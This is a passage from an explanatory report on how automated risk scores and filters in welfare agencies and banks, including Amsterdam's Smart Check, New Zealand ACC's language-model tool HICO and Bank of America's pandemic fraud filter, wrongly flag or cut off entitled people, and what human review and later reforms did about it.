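Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, knowing that earlier Dutch systems had gone badly. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants while finding problems among a larger share of those it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid close substitutes for them, such as postcodes. It also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. When the model flagged an applicant, officials investigated and could request bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

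The city consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others, who approved the experiment. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. It persuaded the city to use fewer variables but wrote in March 2022 that the experiment should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

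The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. City investigators re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It wasn't given anyone's nationality or gender, so these differences presumably arose because other facts, such as a person's address history, were correlated with them.

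The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they bring in a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among applications that were in order, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion that the model had learned from the old cases. In the next test, the two groups were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate.

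The city had tried to correct only for nationality, but the correction had side effects. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that difference also grew.

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias had mostly reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, yet those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

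Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low, which is consistent with the imbalance in the training data. The city could easily have fixed the threshold. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias. The reweighting may have fitted the old applications too closely and not carried over to new ones. The evidence is also limited. Privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests for them, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

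Amsterdam's result shows that passing a bias test on old applications is weak evidence that a model will be unbiased on new ones. It doesn't prove that every risk score must discriminate, because the city tested only one model, trained on a small and unrepresentative set of cases. After dropping the model, the city still had caseworkers with biases of their own.

### A language model that looks for claims to suspend

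New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public insurer that pays injured people part of their lost wages, uses a large language model for a similar job. ACC began a trial of the tool, called HICO (Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes), in October 2025 and rolled it out in June 2026. According to internal documents released to the public broadcaster RNZ, its goal is to find claims that ACC's clinical advisors could quickly suspend (Bradley, 2026, *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*).

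HICO runs on Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model. It reads medical notes, letters from health providers, scans, and transcripts of claimants' "recovery check-in" conversations with their case managers. A claimant who says in one of these conversations that her back feels better may not know that software will read the transcript for signs that her payments could stop.

The trial covered people with bruises, sprains or strains who had received weekly compensation for 70 to 365 days and had both a recent scan and a current medical certificate for being unable to work. ACC has since lowered the minimum to 50 days. It excludes serious injuries and several kinds of sensitive claim.

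In the trial, the model had to classify each claim as "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". Claims labelled "suspend" went to a case manager, who had to treat them as high priority and review them within 72 hours. ACC maintains that HICO makes no recommendations and that any recommendation to suspend comes from a case manager. That may be the formal procedure, but a case manager who receives a claim because software has labelled it "suspend" has in effect been advised to suspend it.

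ACC tried three versions, changing the selection criteria and the prompts (the written instructions to the model). The first marked roughly 80% of claims for potential suspension, and staff who checked them found false positives. The second marked far fewer. ACC settled on the third, which marked about half and which it called more "balanced". A change of wording could therefore greatly affect how many people came under review. ACC has redacted the prompts, so outsiders cannot see what changed.

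Staff who passed a claim to a clinical advisor had to explain "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury". The advisor then received a pre-written question about whether the clinical information supported a link between the symptoms and the injury. That question was fairly neutral, but staff were required to explain only one side of the argument.

Clinical advisors recommended suspension in about 15% of the claims that staff selected by hand, compared with 23.5% with HICO. Bradley describes the tool as much better than staff at finding claims to suspend, but these rates measure how often advisors recommended suspension, not how often claimants were no longer entitled.

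An invented example shows why. Suppose 10% of the claims that staff selected by hand were really ineligible, and advisors recommended suspension for 90% of those and for 6.7% of the eligible ones. That produces the original 15%. The figure could then rise to 23.5% in two very different ways:

| | Selected by hand | HICO selects better | HICO only makes advisors more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
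| Claims that are really ineligible | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Eligible claims recommended for suspension | 6.7% | 6.7% | 16% |
| All claims recommended for suspension | 15% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Recommendations that are wrong | 40% | 23% | 62% |

ACC's published figures fit either explanation, or a combination of the two. To tell them apart, ACC could give advisors a mix of HICO's selections and random claims without labelling them, as DWP does with advances. It could also publish how often claimants have the suspensions overturned.

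Evidence about challenges is thin. Warren Forster, a lawyer who represents claimants, said most of his clients with recent suspensions had overturned them using medical evidence, sometimes after months, according to News Wire's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting. But people with strong cases are more likely to hire a lawyer, and nobody has established how many of his clients HICO had flagged.

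ACC also knows little about what happens to people who leave its long-term claims. RNZ (2025) reported in December that ACC could not accurately determine why 5,333 of 10,682 people had left, so it cannot count departures as recoveries.

Bradley gives two figures for the number of claims HICO has flagged since June, 2,117 and 2,177. Michael Frampton, ACC's deputy chief executive for service delivery, later used the round figure of 2,100. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports him saying that half of the reviews led to no change and the rest led to an increase, a modification or a suspension. At most half of the flags can therefore have led to a suspension, but he could not say how many reviews had each of those three outcomes.

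HICO also cannot have caused most of the recent rise in suspension letters. ACC sent 26,305 in 2024, 54,139 in 2025 and 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. Even if every changed claim had been a suspension, HICO would account for under 2% of the 2026 letters. ACC says it has also begun sending the letters when a medical certificate expires, so part of the increase may reflect a change in paperwork.

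ACC's own analysis of the trial found that the tool treated people fairly across gender, age and ethnicity, but some age groups were too small for a reliable result. ACC's list of risks included staff relying too heavily on the tool and unequal outcomes for Māori.

### When a reviewer corrects the software

Automation bias is excessive trust in automated advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid were more likely than those without it to miss events that the aid failed to report. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

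Public officials may be no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw the same prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow it when it was attributed to the algorithm. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a minority, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them careful. The experiments compared two sources of advice, so they do not show that officials would have reached the same decisions without advice.

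The most encouraging evidence comes from real work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score for each family. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had told them.

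Michigan's reversal rates also suggest that human review reduces errors, but they are less reassuring. The rate was 85% for fully automated fraud findings and 44% where an investigator had taken part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap. An error rate of 44% is also far too high for a process that includes human review.

Reviewers need time to check each case. In DWP's Targeted Case Review, each agent completed an average of about one review a day in 2024-25, which leaves enough time to read the evidence and telephone the claimant. By contrast, a shortage of experienced staff led HMRC to suspend child benefit before checking payroll records.

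Reviewers also need information that the model did not have, or at least a way to get it, because a reviewer who sees only the data behind the score will tend to reach the same conclusion as the model. It is harder to decide how much to tell them about the score. DWP removes the score and does not tell caseworkers which referrals come from the model, which should stop them from deferring to it. But a caseworker who doesn't know why a request looked suspicious may not know what to check. A sensible compromise would be to tell caseworkers which fact is in doubt, such as an unverified address, without showing them the score.

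Case managers' authority to disagree with the tool depends on targets as well as formal powers. RNZ (2025) reported in November that ACC's minister had instructed it to reduce the number of long-term claims, and that it aimed for 11,675 departures in the year to June 2026. No published evidence shows that case managers suspended claims to meet the target, but repeatedly rejecting the tool's suggestions makes the target harder to reach. ACC has hired hundreds of case managers in the past three years, which should give each more time per claim.

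Even good reviewers leave many errors uncorrected when many of the flags are wrong. In the example from the first section, a check wrongly flagged 49,000 entitled people. If reviewers cleared 90% of them, 4,900 would still lose money, and if they cleared 60%, 19,600 would. An agency that wants to know what share its own reviewers clear has to test them, for instance by mixing in cases whose correct answer it already knows.

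In the UK, the quality of human review also affects people's legal rights. Since February 2026, people have had specific rights when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that these rights do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced it.

### Whether better targeting spares honest claimants

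Supporters of risk scores reasonably argue that an agency has to check somebody, and that checking at random or checking everyone bothers far more honest people. Amsterdam, for example, visited the home of every welfare applicant until 2007. If 2% of claims are wrong, an agency choosing at random must check about 5,000 people to find 100 wrong claims, including 4,900 who have done nothing wrong. If 6% of the claims a model selects are wrong, the agency can find the same number by checking about 1,670 people, of whom about 1,570 are honest.

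The agency achieves this saving only if it then carries out fewer checks. Amsterdam planned to do fewer, but its pilot led to more. DWP expanded its Targeted Case Reviews from 25,000 in 2022-23 to 924,000 in 2024-25. Over the same period, the share that found an incorrect claim fell from 32% to 20%, so roughly 740,000 of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were correct. Claimants have two weeks to supply evidence, and DWP can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline.

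It is also unclear how well the existing targeting works. Staff found errors in 24% of randomly sampled claims, compared with 20% in targeted reviews. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures are hard to compare because staff count errors as small as 10p in the random sample but look for larger ones in the reviews. DWP concluded in its own equality analysis that targeting raised the share of reviewed claims found to have errors by around 12 percentage points.

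Those reviews selected claims using simple rules and some random choice. The AI model that DWP was testing in November 2026 is meant to choose claims better, but researchers have warned that it could disadvantage some claimants, according to IBTimes UK. A fair test would compare the model with both the current rules and a random sample, count errors of the same size in each, and report the results by group. An MP asked in October 2026 for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, but DWP's answer, published by UK Parliament, contained none.

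## Why do banks freeze or close the accounts of innocent customers?

Courts and governments order some account freezes. Banks start many others after a warning from their own software, which looks for signs of fraud or money laundering and checks names against sanctions lists. All of these checks also flag innocent customers, who may behave like a criminal or share a name with someone on a list. A bank often loses less by freezing an innocent customer's account than by leaving a criminal's account open.

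### Three systems that can trigger a cutoff

| | Fraud filter | Money-laundering monitoring | Sanctions screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Payments, deposits, and customers' claims that someone stole from them | Transactions over weeks or months, compared with what the bank expects of the customer | Names and dates of birth of customers and the people they pay |
| Threshold | A fixed rule or a high risk score | A pattern that does not fit the customer's profile | A name similar enough to one on a list |
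| Usual action | Decline the payment, hold the deposit or freeze the account | Staff review the alert, then may file a report or close the account | Hold the payment while staff compare other details |

A fraud filter has to work fast, because a thief can move stolen money within minutes. The bank's response can range from holding one cheque until it clears to freezing all the customer's accounts.

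Monitoring for money laundering is slower. US banks must build a risk profile of each customer and watch for transactions that do not fit it, as Sanchez-Adams (2025) told Congress in *Fraud in Focus* on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocate for low-income consumers. Suppose a waitress who normally earns $600 a week sells her car and deposits the $9,000 in cash. The software may raise an alert because the deposit is far above her usual income and just under $10,000, above which US banks must report cash deposits to the government. An analyst can then dismiss the alert, ask her about the money, or file a suspicious activity report.

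Most alerts don't lead to a report. Sanchez-Adams cites a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, in which a sample of the largest US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Law enforcement gave feedback on a median of 4% of the reports. The institute concluded that 90–95% of the people in the reports were probably innocent. The figures don't establish this, because police may use a report without telling the bank, or may lack the time to pursue a real crime. But a report is far from proof, and a bank that closes accounts whenever it files one will close some that belong to innocent people.

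According to Sanchez-Adams, no US law requires a bank to freeze or close an account because it suspects fraud or money laundering. The bank may have to file a report and update the customer's risk profile, but freezing or closing the account is its own choice. But in the UK, a bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime risks committing an offence if it processes the payment before the authorities consent, so filing a report can itself delay the customer's access to the account.

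With sanctions, the law does require banks to freeze the money of anyone whose assets the government has ordered frozen. These people can be hard to identify because many people share a name and one name can have several spellings. Screening software therefore scores how similar a customer's name is to each name on the sanctions list. If the software measures the share of letters that match, a customer called Ivan Petrow scores 90% against a listed Ivan Petrov. If the bank flags every score above 85%, staff will have to check him, and they will probably clear him by his date of birth. If it flags only scores above 95%, it will leave him alone, but it will also miss the listed Petrov if he opens an account as Petrow.

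### Why banks accept so many wrong freezes

Regulators punish banks that miss crime. In May 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank over weak controls on money laundering (OCC, 2026). Such cases can end in large fines, but Bank of America did not have to pay one, according to GRIP, a compliance news service, when it had to correct its monitoring after the OCC alleged that it had reported suspicious activity late.

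Wrongly freezing an account usually costs a bank little by comparison. When the US consumer regulator took action against Wells Fargo for freezing more than a million customers' accounts, the bank had to pay them $150 each, according to the consultancy Klaros.

Suppose a wrong freeze costs a bank $150, and a fraud it fails to stop costs it $5,000 in losses and penalties. If p is the chance that a flagged customer is a criminal, freezing the account saves the bank money on average when p × 5,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 150, or when p is above about 3%. The bank could freeze 97 innocent people to stop three criminals and still save money. If each wrong freeze cost it $1,500, the threshold would be about 23%. Banks also lose the future business of customers they drive away, but a customer with a small balance brings in little. The customer's late fees or eviction cost the bank nothing unless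 a court or regulator makes it pay for them.

Secrecy makes the mistakes harder to correct. Many banks refuse to explain closures because doing so might reveal a suspicious activity report. Sanchez-Adams argues that the law doesn't require this much secrecy, since it only forbids banks to disclose the report, and they can still deal with a customer who thinks the freeze is a mistake. She is right that banks can do more, but the US rule also covers information that would reveal that a report exists, so a cautious bank has some reason to keep quiet. It could still ask the waitress where her $9,000 came from, which would often clear up the suspicion without revealing a report.

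### Bank of America: a filter instead of an investigation

During the pandemic Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states through prepaid debit cards, and in California it was the only bank that did so. The fraud it faced was real. Thieves took money from genuine claimants' cards, while other criminals obtained benefits and then reported thefts that had never happened, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US consumer regulator.)

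When a US customer reports a withdrawal she did not make, the law requires the bank to investigate, normally within ten business days, and puts the burden on the bank to show that she authorised it. Until September 2020, Bank of America's staff might compare the location of the withdrawal with the customer's address, look at footage from the cash machine, or call her. Claims surged that summer. On 28 September, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) for Bank of America, the bank replaced these steps with an automated filter and rejected, without further investigation, any claim that met at least one of its three indicators.

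One of the indicators was that the customer disputed a cash withdrawal made with a PIN, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025). The CFPB did not name the other two, and the court blacked out its description of one of them.

This rule could not distinguish victims of theft from people making false claims, because both would report a withdrawal made with their PIN. The filter therefore rejected every claim about a cash withdrawal, honest or false. Honest claims were probably common, because California's cards had only a magnetic stripe, which is easier for criminals to copy than a chip. The bank had put chips in its other debit cards since 2014, but its contract with the state did not provide for them, and it began issuing chip cards to California claimants only in July 2021.

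The bank also froze the accounts of people whose claims it rejected, which kept them from their money and stopped the state from paying in new benefits. It did this from 28 September 2020 to 17 March 2021, but the freezes failed to take effect from early October to early December. When the bank noticed, it froze most of the missed accounts around 17 December. From 18 March it used blocks instead, which customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank. It kept rejecting claims through the filter until a court injunction stopped it on 8 June 2021.

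The CFPB counted about 188,000 claims that the bank had wrongly rejected. In California, the bank also ran the filter on old cases and, in more than 11,000 of them, took back refunds it had paid after an investigation.

Candace Koole, one of the Californians suing the bank, discovered in a shop on 30 December 2020 that her card no longer worked. Someone had withdrawn $8,760 in nine days. She reported it at once, and the bank froze her account the same day and rejected her claim the next. It refunded her on 6 April 2021, five days after the claimants' lawyers filed a consolidated complaint. Lindsay McClure told the bank that someone had taken $1,003 more than 100 miles from her home. The bank's old procedure included comparing the location of a withdrawal with the customer's home, but under the new procedure it rejected her claim within one business day.

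The rejection letters mentioned "fraud or suspicious activity" but not the freeze. California customers who wanted their accounts back had to prove their identity to the state's unemployment agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving only 1% of incoming calls. The bank had been in contact with the agency several times a week that summer but had not warned it about the filter. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for people whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

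The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would catch innocent people. In an internal presentation from September 2020, the bank acknowledged that identifying the real fraudsters would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" given the volume. The bank may have had too few staff for those reviews, but holding a disputed refund while it cleared the backlog would have protected its money without withholding the claimant's next benefit payment.

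In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million and the OCC (2022) fined it $125 million. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. It also had to repay and compensate customers, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The CFPB's order forbids the bank to reject a claim or freeze an unemployment card account solely because of an automated filter. The bank must consider all the relevant information and generally let California customers prove their identity to it directly.

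According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2021), the injunction of June 2021 barred the bank from considering the filter's results at all when investigating a claim, or using them to justify a freeze, but the later order allows the bank to use a filter as long as it doesn't rely on that alone. How much this protects customers depends on how carefully staff consider the other evidence.

### Wells Fargo: one suspect deposit, every account frozen

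At Wells Fargo, software flagged accounts that seemed to have received a fraudulent deposit, such as a forged cheque, and employees reviewed the flags. From at least 2011 until October 2016, if the bank believed the deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). Customers had no access to their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money.

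The bank agreed to pay over $160 million to the more than one million customers affected. The CFPB's press release blamed a "faulty automated filter", but employees also played a part in the decisions. The order does not give the number of suspect deposits that were genuine, so the one million figure is not a count of false positives. The CFPB objected that the bank had frozen more money than it needed to. If a customer had $2,000 in wages and unknowingly paid in a forged cheque for $300, flagging the cheque was correct, but the bank had no need to withhold the $2,000 as well.

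Wells Fargo had already begun using milder measures by the time of the order. The order required the bank to hold only the suspect deposit, or use another restraint short of a full freeze, whenever that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank could still freeze whole accounts in other cases. The order was part of a $3.7 billion action that also covered car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees, so the total does not measure the harm from the freezes.

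### Whether the orders still apply

Two of the three orders have ended. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January 2025 that the CFPB had terminated its order against the bank. Hill (2026) reported in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* that the OCC had terminated its order against Bank of America in June 2026.

The CFPB's order against Bank of America is due to run until July 2027. There has been no public report of an early end, but the CFPB could still end it early. Under its acting director, Russell Vought, the agency has moved to do so in several settled cases. One of them, about Bank of America's mortgage data, was due to last until at least November 2028, according to National Mortgage News' *Bank of America exits CFPB monitoring three years early*.

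Conduct that an order prohibited can still be illegal after the order ends. US banks still have to investigate disputed transfers, and customers can sue, as the Californians are doing. But the explicit ban on freezing an account solely because a filter flagged it covered only one bank's unemployment cards, and that bank's exclusive contract with California ended in February 2024. A customer of another bank would have to argue that a similar filter was unlawful under general law.

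### The dispute over "debanking"

A bank "debanks" someone when it closes their account or refuses to open one. In US politics, the word usually implies that the bank acted because of the person's views. Conservatives in particular have accused banks of dropping customers for their politics or religion. Consumer advocates such as Sanchez-Adams attribute much of the rise in closures to automated tools for catching fraud and suspicious activity.

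The main official evidence for discrimination is an October 2026 OCC report on the nine largest national banks it supervises. According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), all nine had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' political or religious beliefs or lawful business. Some restricted whole industries, including coal, oil and gas exploration, and firearms. Others lacked clear standards and concerned "reputation risk", the danger that dealing with a customer will make the bank look bad.

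Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, called this "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had "denied, debanked and discriminated against" customers. CBS News reported his conclusion under the headline *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* (2026). The report is good evidence that the policies existed, and some coal companies probably did lose a bank because of a written restriction on them. It is much weaker evidence about individuals. Finding that a policy "may have led" to closures does not show how many accounts a bank closed under it, or how often a customer's politics was the reason. The OCC also carried out the review under a presidential order that assumed there was a problem, which is another reason to examine the underlying cases.

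The numerical evidence is stronger for automated rules. The two enforcement cases alone involved well over a million people, and neither order mentions politics or religion. Sanchez-Adams reports that complaints to the CFPB about closed accounts more than doubled between 2017 and early 2024, which she attributes partly to banks' growing use of AI and other detection tools. But complaints can rise for other reasons, and the enforcement cases are not a representative sample of closures.

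In 2023, after the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked banks and payment firms about account closures. The firms most often cited dormant accounts or concerns about financial crime, and reported no closures made primarily because of a customer's political views. These answers were self-reported, however, and Coutts's internal papers had discussed Farage's views alongside commercial reasons.

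On this evidence, automated risk rules probably account for far more wrongful freezes than political hostility does, though nobody has published the figures that would settle it. The two explanations can overlap. If a bank decides that gun shops are risky and adds that to its scoring model, the software will close accounts automatically because of somebody's judgment about the industry. A church whose account closes without explanation may suspect its beliefs were the cause when the real trigger was a run of cash donations, and neither the church nor a journalist can check because the bank keeps its reasons secret. Regulators could test both explanations by taking a random sample of closures and reading the bank's internal reasons for each.

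US measures have focused on discrimination. President Trump's August 2025 order, "Guaranteeing Fair Access to Banking for All Americans", led to the OCC's review. The OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026) record that regulators also removed further references to reputation risk in June 2026. Removing them may help a gun shop that a bank considers embarrassing, but it would not help the waitress with $9,000 in cash.

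The UK has concentrated on the procedure for closing accounts. Under regulations made in 2025, banks generally have to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account opened since late April 2026. The rules aren't limited to particular reasons for closure, so they could help customers whom software has wrongly flagged. But they have exceptions for suspected crime, and false positives in fraud and money-laundering checks are most likely to fall under those exceptions.

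### Searching accounts for the benefits office

Under the UK's Eligibility Verification Measure, described in the first section, the suspicion that leads to a cutoff would be based on the government's criteria rather than the bank's own rules.

DWP had sent its first notice to a bank by 2 November 2026, according to a minister's written answer published by UK Parliament. The minister would not give the date or name the bank, saying this could help fraudsters avoid the checks and might harm the commercial interests of the few firms taking part. Customers therefore can't find out whether their bank is involved. The measure can cover Universal Credit, Pension Credit, and Employment and Support Allowance, and DWP expects to eventually reach nearly everyone who receives them.

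Banks can disclose balances and details identifying the account and its holder, but not statements, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026). A bank that also sends transactions could face a penalty, according to a DWP factsheet. This restriction protects privacy, but it also withholds information that could clear someone. In the first section's example, DWP might learn the woman's balance but would not see the payment from her brother that explained it.

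DWP states in another version of the factsheet that banks do not share this information on the presumption or suspicion that anyone is guilty of an offence. This distinction also matters inside the bank, because if staff treated a match as a sign of fraud, a customer with a question about her benefits could also come under review for financial crime.

The same Act lets DWP recover benefit debts through a direct deduction order, which instructs a bank to pay DWP from the debtor's account. The power is aimed mainly at people who no longer receive benefits and are not on a payroll, since DWP could already deduct debts from benefits and wages. DWP (2026) published a code of practice for these orders in June. *DWP to ban people from driving to recover benefit debts* (McRae, 2026) reports that DWP began sending letters on 24 June warning debtors to pay. People who owe more than £1,000 could also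 lose their driving licence. Charities told McRae that many of those affected would be vulnerable people who need help to repay.

DWP has promised to test this power gradually too, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' guide, *Banks' and EMIs' new information and account direct deduction obligations*. The two powers are legally separate, but DWP could use both on the same person. Her bank might report a balance that leads DWP to decide it has overpaid her, and the bank might later have to pay the debt from her account. If DWP's decision was wrong, she would have to try to get back money already taken, as many Australians had to under Robodebt.

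## What do automated checks save, and what do they cost entitled people?

The cases described so far became known because they went badly, so they can't show what automated checks do on average. Estimating the average effect requires comparing people affected by a change with similar people who were not. Researchers have done this for two changes to US benefits, with opposite results. Enrolment fell when Indiana replaced local caseworkers with call centres and scanned documents. More people kept their health coverage when four other states repaired the software that renews it automatically.

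### Indiana's welfare automation

In December 2006 Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run its welfare system, hoping to reduce fraud and costs. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Previously, a local caseworker had guided families through the paperwork. Now they applied online or by phone and spoke to a different person on each call. The state still made the final decisions, but a single missing document could lead to a denial, and the notices did not specify what was wrong. The backlog of documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009.

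The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Indiana halted the rollout in January 2009, with 33 counties still not automated, because the system performed poorly. The state ended the contract that December. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) uses the unfinished rollout as a natural experiment. It compares the 59 automated counties with 31 of the other 33, leaving out the two most populous because they were too different.

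The difference-in-differences method compares how enrolment changed in the two groups, to account for a recession that was pushing enrolment up across the state. Suppose food aid enrolment grew by 20% in the other counties and by 2% in the automated ones. Enrolment in the automated counties would then be 15% below the level expected without the new system (1.02 ÷ 1.20 = 0.85), even though it had risen. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is plausible here because their food aid enrolment had moved in parallel for 18 years.

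| | Food aid | Cash aid | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time between renewals | 6–12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Enrolment shortfall after one year | 15% | 24% | 4% |
| Approximate number of people | 37,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| Shortfall six years after the rollout | 3%, not statistically significant | None | 2% |

The headcounts are rough estimates based on September 2007 caseloads, and they overlap because many people received more than one kind of aid.

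Wu and Meyer concluded that the programmes' renewal requirements explained most of the difference. Someone who has to renew twice as often has twice as many chances to lose a benefit over a missing document. Cash aid recipients were also poorer on average, so they might have coped less well with the new system, but the pattern was almost the same among people who had been receiving all three kinds of aid.

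The system tended to remove needier people at renewal, while at the application stage it mostly put off people who were better off. People who left food aid in the automated counties had earlier incomes 7.9% lower than comparable people who left it elsewhere, and were 5.1% more likely to have a disability. Enrolment also fell more in poorer counties.

Some of the missing recipients were probably ineligible, so these shortfalls are not error rates. The share of Indiana's food aid cases with overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the national figure. The Medicaid result is less certain than the other two. Counties received the system in batches, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for the possibility that counties in a batch had shared other changes, the Medicaid effect was no longer statistically significant. The study is strong evidence that removing personal help reduced enrolment,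 but it does not test software that decides eligibility by itself.

### Automatic renewal of Medicaid

Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. To renew someone's coverage automatically, a state checks data it already has, such as wage records and food aid files. If the data show that the person is still eligible, coverage continues without the person having to do anything. Otherwise the state asks the person to fill out a form, so a gap in the data doesn't immediately end coverage.

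States stopped removing most people from Medicaid during the pandemic. When they resumed in 2023, they had to review more than 90 million people. Farrell's *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements* reports that about 70% of those who lost coverage in the first months had not completed the paperwork. In July 2023, Oregon renewed 86% of people automatically, while Pennsylvania renewed under 5%. TechTarget's *Auto-renewals in Medicaid prevented coverage losses* reports that by September the federal government had found 30 states carrying out automatic renewals incorrectly.

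Farrell worked on a six-person federal team that helped states find faults in their software. One system multiplied quarterly income by 12 to get annual income, so a person who earned $3,000 a quarter appeared to earn $36,000 a year instead of $12,000. Other software rejected children because their parents were ineligible. Hawaii fixed its problems in two weeks.

Farrell and four colleagues then compared California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin with states the team had not helped. Automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points, all renewals rose by 7.7 points, and denials for procedural reasons fell by 8.3 points. So only about a third of the additional automatic renewals went to people who would otherwise have lost coverage or still been waiting. For most of the others, the repairs just removed the need for a form. Farrell was evaluating his own team's work, and these figures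 don't show how many of the additional renewals went to people who were no longer eligible. But the gains were large, and correcting an arithmetic error could plausibly produce them.

Many people still lose coverage for procedural reasons. In May 2026, 5.7 million people were due for renewal, according to the *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. States renewed 48% automatically and 20% using a form. They found 5% ineligible and dropped 15%, or about 850,000 people, for procedural reasons. Some of those people had probably found other insurance or become ineligible. But the share dropped for procedural reasons ranged from 4% to 46% between states, which is hard to explain by differences in how many people had become ineligible.

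From January 2027, adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid will have to renew every six months instead of every year. Many will also have to show 80 hours of work, study or community service a month. Landi (2026) reports in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* that the federal government has let states delay cutoffs for non-compliance until the end of June. Nebraska introduced its work requirement early, and Galewitz (2026), in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, attributes coverage losses there mainly to paperwork. The Indiana results suggest that more frequent renewals will cause more people to lose coverage this way unless states can do most renewals automatically.

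### Errors and delays without automation

Human administration also harms entitled people. Missouri's food aid interviews, described in the first section, depended on staff answering the phone. Daw and colleagues explain that such call centres are hard to staff because the rules are complicated and only certain public employees may work on eligibility.

Staff can also apply the rules wrongly. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment insurance, denied one worker's claim because forecasts showed employment in the worker's occupation falling by 0.9%. It denied a mother's claim because she was looking after her children while out of work. Neither reason was lawful, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the state legislature's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office. Between 2019 and 2021, workers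 who appealed against EDD won more than half the time, compared with less than a quarter in other states.

During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, mostly because it had not received or processed identity documents in time. Each of its field offices had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of the disqualified claimants appealed, and 78% of them won. That rate may not apply to those who didn't appeal, but it is high enough to suggest that many of them were eligible too. Software that sorted the mail or verified identities could have helped them.

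### California's two errors

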